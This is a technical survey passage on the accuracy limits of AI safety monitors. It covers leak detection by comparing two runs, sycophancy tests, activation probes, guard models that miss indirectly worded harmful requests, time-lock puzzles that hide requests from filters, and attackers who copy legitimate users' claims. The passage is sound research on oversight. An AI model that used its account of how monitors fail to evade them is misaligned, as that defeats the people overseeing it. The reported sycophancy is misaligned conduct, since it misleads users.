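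The 60.9% probably understates what these models could do. The basic instructions were to judge whether the session was "safe to release" and did not describe a leak, so a model could reasonably treat a blood type in an address field as a harmless bug. Some of the "unused" evidence was therefore something nobody had told the monitor to look for. The models also had at most 40 tokens for their answer, which is enough for a verdict but hardly any reasoning.

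Xu concludes that the shortfall is mostly not a matter of capability, partly because stronger models did not have noticeably smaller gaps. However, a comparison of nine models could reveal only a very strong relationship, and all nine are now well behind the best. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about newer models. It tests whether monitors can find the decisions in an AI agent's work that its user ought to check. In one test, on logs of real programming sessions, an ordinary program first regrouped each log into requests, actions and responses. Regrouping adds no evidence, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot raise the accuracy ceiling. Scores for identifying the right decision still rose for seven of eight models, from 0.378 to 0.480 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.480 to 0.493 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores concern decisions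 worth checking, not harm, but they suggest that newer monitors also leave evidence unused when logs are long.

### Properties that only two runs reveal

A leaked address of the right kind looks innocent because the text alone doesn't show whether it was leaked. A response leaks if it depends on another customer's data, meaning the system would have answered differently had that data been different. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) discusses an old security policy of this form, *noninterference*, under which the actions of users with access to secrets must not affect what other users see. Whether one run of a system satisfies this policy depends on its other runs. *Hypercontracts* (2021) classifies noninterference as a *2-safety* property because it takes at least two runs to show a violation.

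A leak of this sort happened in March 2023, when a bug in ChatGPT's data storage sometimes returned one user's data in response to another user's request. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the mix-up usually caused an error, but the result looked valid when the stray data was of the expected type. OpenAI's fixes included a check that the returned data matches the requesting user. That check can use the user's identity, which a monitor reading the conversation might not have.

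Sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user, poses the same problem. If a user says that remote work is better and the model agrees, it may be flattering the user, or it may give that answer to everyone. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested this by having users state each side. A model counts as sycophantic on a topic if it agrees with each side more than 60% of the time, and as opinionated if the two agreement rates differ by more than 40 points. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, likewise compared prompts that differ only in the answer the user hints at. On posts about moral conflicts, Mistral Large 3 gave a verdict roughly three times as often when the user hinted at it as when the user hinted at the opposite.

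A single response may show signs of sycophancy even when identifying it for certain requires comparing two. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models neutral questions about everyday choices, then asked again as a user who preferred the opposite of the model's usual answer. They labelled a response sycophantic if the model switched sides. Detectors then judged each response on its own, without seeing the question. The best detector trained on labelled responses reached an average AUROC of 70.1%, against 59.0% and 53.6% for two language models without this training. Part of the signal may be the opinion itself, since a response that calls cleaning up after pets bad is probably a reversal. The trained detector's results indicate that TV is above 0 for these responses and that much of the other two models' error was avoidable.

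### What a second run adds

Xu removed all such traces by using only leaked values of the right kind, and then gave the monitors more to work with. A second run repeats the request after someone has changed the other customer's data. If the stated value changes as well, the first response depended on that data. In a separate test, monitors received the user's true value from storage. Some monitors also got a comparison rule, which told them to block the response if the values differed and to approve it if they were identical. The averages for balanced accuracy were:

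| Evidence | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One transcript and the stored true value | 68.2% | 100.0% |

The monitors that had to predict the second run's value applied the rule to their own prediction. Only 1.2% of the predictions matched the real value, although random guessing among the four values would be right 25% of the time. Most of the time, the models repeated the value they had already read. A model that predicted better would still give no more accurate verdicts, because it would be working from the same transcript, for which TV is 0.

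Nobody can tell from such a transcript whether the response is a leak or clean, so the right verdict is "cannot verify". When the monitors could give that verdict, they did so in only 12.6% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean responses.

Extra evidence helped little without the rule, and one model scored 49% even when given the true value. With the rule, all six models in that test scored 100%. On two executed runs with the rule, individual models scored between 70% and 100%. Xu attributes the ten points lost on average to the difficulty of producing a comparison during an attack. But if some models scored 100% on the same kind of pairs, the pairs contained enough evidence. An ordinary program could also compare two short values without mistakes, so the ten points look like more avoidable error.

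The remedy also worked unevenly on other tasks. For sycophancy, Xu kept only cases in which the model's verdict agreed with the user, so that honest and sycophantic transcripts were identical. Monitors scored 49.6% when given one transcript and 83.9% on average when given two runs and the rule. However, GPT-4o-mini, which was nearly perfect on leaks, stayed at 50%, and GPT-4o dropped from 99% to 89% when it received the rule. On leaks within longer sessions, five of seven models held steady or improved as sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, while the other two lost up to 39 points. A company would have to test each monitor on each property and at realistic session lengths.

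Some working defences already use a second run. *MELON* (2025), which protects AI agents from instructions that attackers hide in web pages or files, runs the agent again with a neutral task in place of the user's. If the agent still makes a similar tool call, the call probably came from the hidden instructions rather than the user.

Running the system a second time can reveal harm only if the harm is in how the system behaves. In the shop example, repeating the request would produce the same kind of flaw analysis for the tester and the intruder, because they differ only in what they do with it afterwards.

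### Random differences between runs

Language models can give different answers to the same input, even when they always pick the most likely next word, which makes it harder to compare two runs. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the variation to rounding. The order in which a computer adds numbers slightly changes the total, and that order can depend on which other requests the server is processing in the same batch. If two words are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) likewise notes that the arithmetic for a request changes when it is processed alongside different requests. This complicates leak tests, since changing another customer's data may itself reword a response that leaks nothing.

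If a monitor blocks a response whenever the two runs differ in any way, its false-alarm rate is the probability that two clean runs differ. That probability is close to 100% for a model that picks its words at random. If random variation can also produce every response that a leak can, no pair of runs proves a leak, so the monitor has to estimate how often each response occurs before and after the change in the other customer's data. As with repeated outputs from one account, halving the TV between the two distributions quadruples the number of runs needed.

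The same problem arises in other fields. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) checks whether a commercial service runs the model it advertises by comparing samples from the service with samples from a reference copy. Because the number of possible texts is so large, the paper looks for tests that work with few samples. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) counts how often a model changes its answer after a user objects, then subtracts how often it does so in a control conversation that is identical except for the objection. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes statistical comparisons like those in *Model Equality Testing* from checks that repeat a run with the same random seed. Reusing the seed removes the variation due to random word choice but not that due to rounding.

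A monitor can also avoid most of the noise by comparing only the fact that matters. Xu let the system reword its responses freely, redrew the other customer's data from the four possible values for each run, and told monitors to compare only the stated value across k runs. A leak then goes unnoticed only if all k draws are the same, which happens with probability 4^(1−k), or 25% for two runs and 1.6% for four. With no false alarms, the best possible balanced accuracy is 87.5% for two runs and 99.2% for four. The monitors scored 88.4% and 99.3%, which differ from these limits only by chance.

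### Narrow and broad comparisons

A monitor that compares only one fact will miss leaks in the rest of the response. When Xu had responses mention a second personal detail in passing, monitors told to compare only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks in the second detail. They flagged 0.9% of clean responses. Monitors told to block on any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the second detail but flagged 75.7% of clean responses.

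The trade-off follows from a simple model. Suppose a response has m parts, a leak is equally likely to be in any of them, and each part varies harmlessly between runs with probability q, independently of the others. A monitor that compares s of the parts stays silent on a clean response only if none of the s varies, which has probability (1 − q)^s. Its balanced accuracy works out to

½ + ½ × (s/m) × (1 − q)^s.

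With 20 parts and a q of 10%, no choice beats comparing ten parts, which gives a balanced accuracy of just 58.7%. If q falls to 1%, the monitor can compare all 20 parts and reach 90.9%. Reducing harmless variation, for example by comparing meanings instead of wording, therefore improves accuracy far more than choosing the parts well. The formula is only approximate for real text, because rewording one sentence tends to change its neighbours too.

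GPT-4o was instructed to block on any difference, but it did not apply this literally. It flagged only 6% of clean responses and caught 40% of leaks in the passing detail, a balanced accuracy of 67% on those leaks. The narrow comparison averaged 50% and the broad one 57%, so some judgment about which differences matter seems to help. However, a company could hardly accept missing 60% of such leaks.

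### A biased test that two model judges approved

All of these results depend on the test's stated TV being exact. In the first version, Xu wrote one pair of values by hand for each of the 40 kinds of record and asked two leading language models whether a single transcript could reveal the leak. Both models approved all 40 pairs. But in 25 of the 28 pairs with a natural order, the other customer's value was the larger, later or higher-ranking one. If the order were random, an imbalance at least that great would occur about 3 times in 100,000. A monitor could therefore beat chance by blocking large values, even if it could not recognize a leak.

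Drawing the values at random removed the bias and overturned three findings. A model that had seemed unable to exceed 50% under any procedure reached 79%. The finding that reasoning makes monitors worse was reversed. Monitors that had the stored true value but no rule fell from 90% to 68.2%, because they had relied partly on the size of the values.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found the same weakness in language models used to check grammar tests. In one set of sentence pairs, the study counted 5.5% as faulty, but a panel of models flagged 1.7%. The models nearly always agreed with the intended label, which makes them look accurate as long as most labels are right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) audits public benchmarks for labels that can be guessed from superficial cues, and recommends publishing the results of these checks beside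 the main score.

The leak study has a single author, Xu, uses mostly artificial transcripts, and lists exact versions for only seven of its nine models. A fourth claim, that the gap is unrelated to capability, also had to be dropped, because the instruction to check the kind of value closed most of the gap. The result at a TV of 0 is a theorem, so none of this affects it, but the sizes of the avoidable errors could differ considerably with current models, longer answers or other instructions.

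## Limits of a particular classifier, feature set or computing budget

Xu could measure avoidable error because a program had set the ceiling in advance. On other tests, researchers don't know TV and have only the scores of the monitors they tried. Those scores only put a lower bound on the ceiling. If a monitor reaches a balanced accuracy of 90%, the ceiling of ½ + TV/2 is at least 90%, so TV is at least 0.8, ignoring sampling error. If the best of twenty monitors reaches 60%, TV is at least 0.2 but could still be 1.

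### Matched requests

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested activation probes on pairs of requests about the same subject, one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each pair by hand. The labels describe the action requested, not the person asking, so the shop's tester and the intruder would get the same label for the same request.

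For each of five open models, Schwarz built a simple probe from the difference between the average activations for 100 harmful requests and for 100 ordinary ones. A request's score was how far its activations lay along the direction of that difference. Schwarz set the threshold at the score that 95% of another 100 harmful requests exceeded.

On a broad test of 320 harmful and 250 harmless requests, the five probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 and blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless requests. On the main set of 70 matched pairs, their AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The probes still detected 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones (69 of 70 for the Llama 3.1 8B probe).

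The probes scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. But scores varied from one pair to the next, so a harmless request on one subject often scored above a harmful request on another, and no single threshold worked well. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using matched pairs, balanced accuracy on pairs held back for testing was still only 67% to 77%.

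The 77% is not the ceiling, because activations from three of the models contained enough information to do better. Schwarz trained new classifiers on these activations, using the labels of the matched pairs, and tested them on pairs that they had not seen. Their AUROC was 0.980 to 0.995 and their balanced accuracy 89% to 96%. The best result implies a TV of about 0.93 or more on these pairs. They also worked on two further sets, of 120 and 217 pairs, with AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982. The new classifiers used activations from a different point in the model than the original probes did, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

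Much of the gain did not require labels from matched pairs. Schwarz fitted two other kinds of probe to a more varied collection of about 4,000 requests that included none of the matched pairs. These probes had AUROCs of 0.943 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs. With thresholds from the same collection, they detected 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. That is far better than the original probes, but a company might well find it unacceptable, and detection fell as low as 56% on the other sets of pairs.

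Other classifiers trained on the original broad data made the opposite mistake. They detected only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests, though they blocked at most 21% of the harmless partners. Schwarz says that these results do not establish a common lower bound on error.

The matched pairs may also be easier than real look-alike cases. Three classifiers that used only the text reached AUROCs of 0.908 to 0.955 after training on matched labels, and two of them only counted words or strings of letters. Some of the textual differences reflect the different actions requested. Others may come from the models that drafted the requests, or from the one person who selected them. A language model used to check the pairs rated the two requests as sharing a topic in 93% of cases, but as framed alike in only 72%. A high TV on these pairs therefore doesn't show that TV is high for requests from real users.

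By the data-processing inequality, activations could not have raised the accuracy ceiling here, because the models computed them from the request alone. At most, they make the difference between harmful and benign cases easier for a simple classifier to use, and even that advantage can be small. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) trained probes and text classifiers on the same examples and tested them on reworded requests for 15 models. Probes that used activations from the end of the request did about as well as classifiers that used a standard numerical summary of the text.

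Probes that took activations from just before the reply did better. They caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. But their scores followed each model's decision to refuse, so such probes are of little use when the model is fully willing to answer. Part of the gain also came from refusals that the study's phrase list had missed.

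### Indirect wording

A monitor adds protection only on requests that the model would answer, and benchmark scores usually ignore this. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and used a language model to produce versions at three levels of explicitness (indirect, direct and blunt). The versions were meant to keep the same intent. Two people checked a sample of 100, and one judged that the intent was unchanged in 97 cases and the other in all 100. Gemma-4-31B, the protected model, got eight attempts at each request. It gave harmful help at least once on 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

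Karne then ran seven monitors on the requests, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from WildChat. Four of them read the text, and the other three use Gemma's activations. On the indirect versions, all seven caught a larger share of what Gemma refused than of what it answered:

| Monitor | Evidence | Detection, refused requests | Detection, answered requests |
|---|---|---:|---:|
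| Llama Guard 3 | text | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | text | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | text | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | text | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | activations | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | activations | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | activations | 66% | 24% |

This barely showed in the AUROC scores, which were 0.83 or higher on the indirect versions for every monitor except Llama Guard 3 (0.70).

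Gemma may have answered milder requests than it refused, which could explain the gap in detection. Karne checked this by splitting the results into eight categories of harm. With the four text monitors pooled, detection was 1.13 to 1.88 times as high for refused requests as for answered ones in every category. Severity could still vary within a category, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

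The monitors apparently treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne tested this in Qwen3Guard by computing the average change in its activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request, then adding that change while the monitor processed other indirect requests. Among requests that Gemma answers, the share flagged rose from 26% to 100% with no change to the text. A change computed from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%, and a random change of the same size had no effect. This is one experiment on one monitor, but it suggests that much of the verdict depended on phrasing.

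### Stacking monitors with the same evidence

Karne tested whether a second monitor would catch what the first one missed, using 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them. When either monitor in a pair could raise a flag and each kept its own threshold, the best pair missed 108. But that pair flagged 1.8% of harmless requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when allowed the same rate.

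When either monitor in a pair could raise a flag and the pair's combined false-alarm rate was held at 1%, the best of the 21 pairs missed 163 requests, more than the best single monitor. All seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging two monitors' scores instead beat the best single monitor for only one pair, which missed 133.

The disappointing results from pairing monitors seem to come mostly from the shared false-alarm budget. If two monitors together may flag only 1% of harmless requests, each needs a stricter threshold than a single monitor allowed to flag 1% alone. Karne instead attributes the results to the monitors missing the same requests. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the monitors did miss more requests together than they would have if their misses were independent, but the excess was never more than 23 of the 344. Even with independent misses, the best pair would have missed about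 149, only slightly fewer than the 153 for one monitor.

### Retraining on wording

If these misses were due to a ceiling, no training could have removed them. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the rest, including 105 indirect ones that Gemma answers. Each version also trained on harmless requests, and each had its threshold reset to flag 1% of WildChat:

| Training data | Detection, answered indirect requests | False alarms, harmless indirect requests | False alarms, harmless requests with alarming words |
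|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

The version with the highest detection rate had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, because only its harmful examples contained such wording. It flagged 16% of harmless requests that were worded indirectly. When the harmless examples also covered all three levels, that rate fell to 1.1% and detection stayed at 89%. By the bound d ≤ f + TV, the TV between the harmful and harmless indirect requests in this test is at least about 0.88, so the original monitor's 24% was far below the limit.

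The last version in the table still flagged 9.4% of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Karne cut that to 4.8% by adding harmless examples with such words at all three levels and penalising the monitor in training for moving its scores on harmless text. The detection rate hardly changed, at 88%.

Karne also trained the monitor on the harmful requests in their original wording plus examples from OR-Bench, a public set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Detection of harmful indirect requests that had been answered fell to 4%. Most of the OR-Bench examples are also indirect, so the monitor had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign that a request was harmless. A company that saw only this result could wrongly conclude that indirect requests were impossible to classify.

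The argument for retraining has a gap, though. Karne counts an indirect request as harmful because its writer started from a harmful one, but someone with an innocent purpose might send the same words. The test didn't cover that case, because its harmless requests were everyday ones in indirect form. The 89% shows that the monitor can separate the two sets of texts, but not how often a person who sends such an indirect request means harm. The original ceiling still applies to requests that both kinds of people send.

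### Evidence that fades before the verdict

Sometimes a monitor computes the relevant distinction internally but leaves it out of its answer. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, looked for such cases in records of AI agents that use software tools. They took 180 pairs of records from an existing benchmark, TraceSafe. The records in each pair have byte-identical messages and final actions, and differ only in the description of the tool the agent calls. In one pair, the agent logs in to a social-media account with the user's name and password. The tool's two inputs have clear names and descriptions in the safe record, but are single letters with no explanation in the unsafe one.

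A monitor given only the messages and the action would have a TV of 0 on these pairs and could not beat 50%. The monitors in the study also received the tool descriptions, so the full observations differed, but the verdict scores of three guard models still ranked the unsafe record above its partner no more often than chance. Jiao and Anderson then averaged the difference in the guards' activations between unsafe and safe records at each layer, and used it to rank the records in pairs left out of the average. At the best layer, this method ranked the unsafe record higher in up to 94% of pairs for the guards and up to 98% for general-purpose models.

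To test whether the probe had only detected that some tool had a poor description, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. In Qwen3-4B, the probe ranked these records above the safe originals only 54% of the time, compared with 98% for the unsafe records. It evidently responded to whether the agent used the badly described tool. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker towards the last layer, which a guard uses to produce its verdict.

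This is good evidence that the guards' errors on these pairs were avoidable, but it is less clear that the errors reflect defects in the guards. Two of the three guards are content filters, and a missing description is not obviously harmful content. The third, AgentDoG, does specialise in agent records. Nobody ran the tool again after the edit, so the label marks a hazard specified by the benchmark, not observed damage. The probe, unlike the guards, was trained on labelled pairs, which gave it examples of what counted as "unsafe".

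In the same study, accuracy also depended heavily on the labelled training data. Jiao and Anderson trained probes on Qwen3-4B with records from six benchmarks and scored them by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over the safe and unsafe classes. On TraceSafe records held back for testing, the probes scored 78% to 89% when the training data included other TraceSafe records. When it included none, they scored 42% to 48% on the whole benchmark, about the same as the existing guards. Either score could be mistaken for a measure of the benchmark's difficulty, although the underlying model was the same.

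### Eighteen failing classifiers

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, reports that 18 classifiers all failed a safety test and draws the general conclusion that "no classifier escapes". The classifiers accepted or rejected random changes to a 240-parameter neural network rather than judging AI outputs. The network steers a simulated robot around three obstacles, and a change counted as unsafe if the robot then hit one.

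The standard they failed is unusual. Scrivens imagines a system that goes on changing itself forever and requires its total risk to stay limited. If the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n with probability δₙ, the sum of all the δₙ must therefore be finite. The system must also keep improving forever, so if the gate accepts a safe change at step n with probability tₙ, the sum of all the tₙ must be infinite.

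Any classifier with a constant, nonzero error rate fails the first condition. Even one that wrongly accepts one unsafe change in a billion fails, because adding a billionth endlessly gives an infinite total. In one of Scrivens's tests on artificial data, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and a classifier with a tiny fraction of that error rate would have failed too. Failing this condition is therefore almost no indication of how accurate a classifier is.

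To pass, a gate would have to become stricter at every step. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that this does not help when safe and unsafe changes overlap. The proof starts from a bound on each step,

tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where β is below 1 and both constants depend on how much the distributions differ. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart, and the gate keeps δₙ at 1/n². One valid choice of constants is C = 2.72 and β = 2/3, so tₙ is at most 2.72/n^(4/3). Those terms add up to less than 10. With one safe proposal per step, the gate would accept fewer than ten of them on average, however long it ran.

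The result holds whenever the risk δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. Scrivens notes that it can fail if δₙ shrinks more slowly but still has a finite sum, and gives a separate ceiling for a finite number of steps. With the same bell curves, a million steps and a total risk of 1, a classifier could accept about 87 safe changes. This is the ordinary trade-off between the two kinds of error at an extremely strict threshold. The mathematics seems sound.

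The theorem's overlap assumption fails for at least ten of the 18 classifiers. The theorem describes classifiers that first reduce each change to a small number of features, and it requires that unsafe changes can produce any feature values that safe ones can. This is plausible for the five classifiers that used 13 hand-made features. But ten others had all 240 parameters, alone or together with those features. The simulation that decides whether a change is safe is deterministic and has fixed starting points, so the parameters fully determine the label. For a classifier that has all of them, η is always 0 or 1, TV is 1 and the Bayes error is zero.

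The failures with full parameters must therefore have another cause, most likely too little training data. A deep network classified all 1,000 of its training examples correctly but still made many mistakes on new ones, which is the usual sign of memorisation. Scrivens also cites the failure of an optimal classifier, but that classifier is optimal only for bell-shaped data.

Scrivens's own remedy confirms that the parameters contain enough information. If a network keeps the robot at least a distance m from every obstacle, and a parameter change of size 1 can move the robot's path by at most L, then any change smaller than m/L is safe. A gate that accepts exactly those changes never accepts an unsafe one, provided L is correct. Scrivens calls this verification, not classification, but the gate takes in the parameters and accepts or rejects them, so it is also a classifier. The theorem would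 rule it out if safe and unsafe parameters really overlapped.

The limit on the size of a change, m/L, was 0.0073, and the gate accepted all 500 changes with no mistakes. A gate that accepted every change would have done equally well on this test. The other classifiers were tested on changes about 30 times larger, with a typical size of about 0.15. That is twenty times the limit, so the gate would reject almost all of them.

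The theorem is still useful for a company whose monitor has access only to features on which harmful and harmless cases overlap. Scrivens says that the formal results apply only to gates on parameter changes. They don't establish that classifiers of AI outputs must fail, since cases that overlap in the 13 chosen features may still differ in other evidence. Tests on a robot controller can't show whether harmful and harmless outputs overlap in everything a monitor could observe. That would take data from the traffic being monitored.

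### Evidence that takes too long to use

More training would not help a monitor if finding the difference between harmful and harmless cases took more computation than the monitor has available. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Ball and colleagues, proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, an attacker can easily construct prompts that lead to harmful behaviour but that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless prompts. The paper also describes a setting in which filtering the model's outputs is computationally intractable.

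The cryptographic tool is a *time-lock puzzle*, which locks a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of work. In a classic design, the key is the result of squaring a number many times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N at each step. Whoever made N by multiplying two secret primes can use a shortcut to create the puzzle quickly. Everyone else has to do all the squarings, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

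Suppose a filter has one second to check each prompt, the model has a minute to respond, and an attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that takes ten seconds to solve. The filter sees only what look like random characters, as it would if the puzzle hid a recipe, but the model solves the puzzle and follows the request. Given enough time, anyone could tell the two prompts apart without error, so TV is practically 1 and the ceilings derived from it place no limit on accuracy. But if A is restricted to sets that a program can recognise within one second, the largest value of P₁(A) − P₀(A) is close to 0, and the filter does no better than chance.

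In the division of error into three parts, this loss would count as missing knowledge for the class of one-second monitors, although its cause is a lack of time. The same applies to detectors of AI-written text that lack the seed. A filter given a minute could solve the attacker's puzzle, but in the shop example no amount of computation could distinguish the tester from the intruder, because their conversations are identical.

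The result depends on several conditions:

- Time-lock puzzles must exist. Cryptographers have good candidates, but like most of modern cryptography they rest on problems that nobody has proved to be hard.
- The filter must have less computing time than the model it protects. This is realistic, since companies choose monitors partly for being cheap, but it is a choice.
- The model must be able to open the puzzle and willing to act on what it finds. The theorem says that some such models exist, not that every model on the market is one.
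- Harmless prompts must leave room for text that looks random, or the locked request would stand out.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety, and that a system's judgment cannot be separated from its intelligence. This follows for a guarantee against every possible attacker, but leaves open how well a monitor could do with access to the model's internals. Once the model has solved the puzzle that hides a harmful request, it has to represent the request somewhere in order to act on it, and a probe might find it there. If the model used a programming tool to do the repeated squaring that solves the puzzle, the decoded request might also appear in the transcript, where a monitor of the whole exchange could read it.

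The theorem also gives no error rate for ordinary traffic. It concerns prompts that an attacker builds to exhaust the filter's computing budget, and most people who misuse a model probably don't write such prompts. The intruder in the shop example typed a plain sentence and pasted in some code, and any filter can read both in full within its time limit.

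## When the same answer serves a lawful and a harmful use

The tester and the intruder in the shop example differ only in what they later do with the flaw analysis, so a monitor of the conversation has to treat them alike. The company can still decide how much to tell both of them. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) derives the minimum help that attackers must receive for legitimate users to get answers of a given value.

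The derivation makes three assumptions. First, any answer that is useful to a legitimate user is also useful to an attacker, though perhaps less so. Second, attackers can reproduce a legitimate user's evidence by sending the same request, claiming the same job and giving the same replies to questions. Third, the safeguard decides before anyone uses the answer.

### The least help attackers can receive

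The setup is a single request, including the user's claims about who they are and why they are asking. The *menu* is the list of answers the company could give, from a refusal to a full solution. Each answer a has a value u_B(a) for the legitimate user and u_M(a) for the attacker, both between 0 and 1. An attacker can read an answer before choosing how to misuse it, so u_M(a) is its value for whichever misuse under consideration it helps most. Both values measure how much the answer helps when it is released, not the damage done later.

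The company may also choose among answers at random, giving answer a with probability μ(a). If legitimate users must get an average value of at least q, the least average help to attackers is

Γ(q) = the minimum of Σ μ(a) u_M(a) over all μ for which Σ μ(a) u_B(a) ≥ q.

The paper describes four possible answers to a request for vulnerability analysis but gives them no values. Suppose they are these:

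| Answer | Value to a legitimate user | Value to an attacker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Mitigation advice that names no flaw | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Root-cause analysis without a working attack | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Full exploit | 1 | 0.95 |

If the target q is 0.7, the company can give everyone the root-cause analysis, which is worth 0.4 to attackers. It could also reach 0.7 by giving the full exploit to a random 70% of users and refusing the rest, but attackers would then get 0.665 on average. Giving the exploit to half the users and the mitigation advice to the other half also reaches 0.7, but attackers would get 0.525 on average. No mix that reaches 0.7 gives attackers less than the root-cause analysis does, so Γ(0.7) = 0.4.

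Γ is much smaller for lower targets. Γ(0.4) is only 0.1, and choosing between mitigation advice and root-cause analysis by coin toss gives Γ(0.55) = 0.25. A company that wants legitimate users to get everything they could use has to accept Γ(1) = 0.95.

In this menu, every answer except a refusal gives attackers some help, so Γ(q) is above 0 for every q above 0. This is a weak result, because the minimum could be tiny. If the root-cause analysis were worth 0.001 to an attacker, few companies would mind giving it out. The theorem rules out only limits on attacker help that are below Γ(q), and whether a company wants a limit that low depends on the values in its own menu.

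### Why more questions do not help

Questioning users first doesn't help the company in the theorem, because the company commits to a policy and the attacker studies it before choosing what to say. He can then give the replies a legitimate user would give, however many questions the safeguard asks and however it varies them. The intruder, for example, could claim that the shop's code was his.

Both groups therefore receive the same mix of answers. The mix is worth at least q to legitimate users, so by the definition of Γ it is worth at least Γ(q) to this attacker. The company can also limit every attacker to Γ(q) by ignoring the transcripts and giving everyone the best mix. The lowest worst-case help is therefore exactly Γ(q), and asking questions does not reduce the help available to an attacker who copies perfectly.

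For a monitor that can only pass or block, the theorem reduces to the earlier result that the monitor must flag identical cases at the same rate. The theorem extends that result to graded answers and to conversations in which the attacker chooses what to say. It holds however much computing power the safeguard has, whereas the result about time-lock puzzles assumes that this power is limited.

According to *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, a system can have only two of three properties: useful answers, a low limit on the help any attacker gets, and access without a credential. Refusing everyone gives up useful answers, giving everyone the best mix gives up the low limit, and checking credentials gives up open access.

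Splitting a task across sessions does not change the total. If each session has its own target and its own minimum, the minimums add up, even if the safeguard remembers every earlier session. But repetition helps an attacker who needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has at least a 5% chance of success, no matter how many earlier attempts failed, 50 attempts give at least a 92% chance of at least one success.

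### How good a credential must be

Few attackers will copy a legitimate user perfectly. If δ is the total variation distance between the legitimate transcripts and the attacker's best imitation of them, the minimum falls by at most δ. If a conversation has ten user messages, and the attacker's version of each differs from the genuine one by at most 0.01, then δ is at most 0.1 and the minimum in the example is between 0.3 and 0.4.

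A larger reduction takes evidence that attackers cannot easily obtain. The paper calls such evidence a *trusted credential* if it also predicts how the holder will use the answer. Let d be the total variation distance between the credential's distributions for legitimate and malicious use, and let β be the most help the company will tolerate giving any attacker. The letter η, which stood for the probability of harm in earlier formulas, here means the attacker's remaining error in copying everything other than the credential. The company can meet both its targets only if

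β + d + η ≥ Γ(q).

The safeguard can treat the two groups differently only to the extent that their evidence differs. The credential adds at most d to that difference, and imperfect copying adds at most η. Since no answer is worth more than 1 to an attacker, this difference lowers the average help he gets by at most d + η.

Suppose the company wants to give legitimate users help of 0.7 while limiting attackers to 0.1, and attackers copy perfectly, so η is 0. Then d must be at least 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Since the ceiling is ½ + d/2, the credential must predict use with a balanced accuracy of at least 65%.

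A credential that just meets this condition may still be far too weak. Suppose every legitimate user has the credential and so do 70% of attackers. Treating its holders as legitimate gives a balanced accuracy of exactly 65%. The company can refuse the 30% of attackers who lack it but has to give the rest the root-cause analysis, so the average help to attackers is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Lowering that to 0.1 would require that at most 25% of attackers have the credential, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of at least 87.5%.

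Other credentials would need less, but even the most informative kind, which reveals some users' purposes with certainty and nothing about the rest, would need about 71% with this menu. For attackers to get no help, at least 70% of legitimate users must hold credentials that no attacker can obtain.

### How well the assumptions hold

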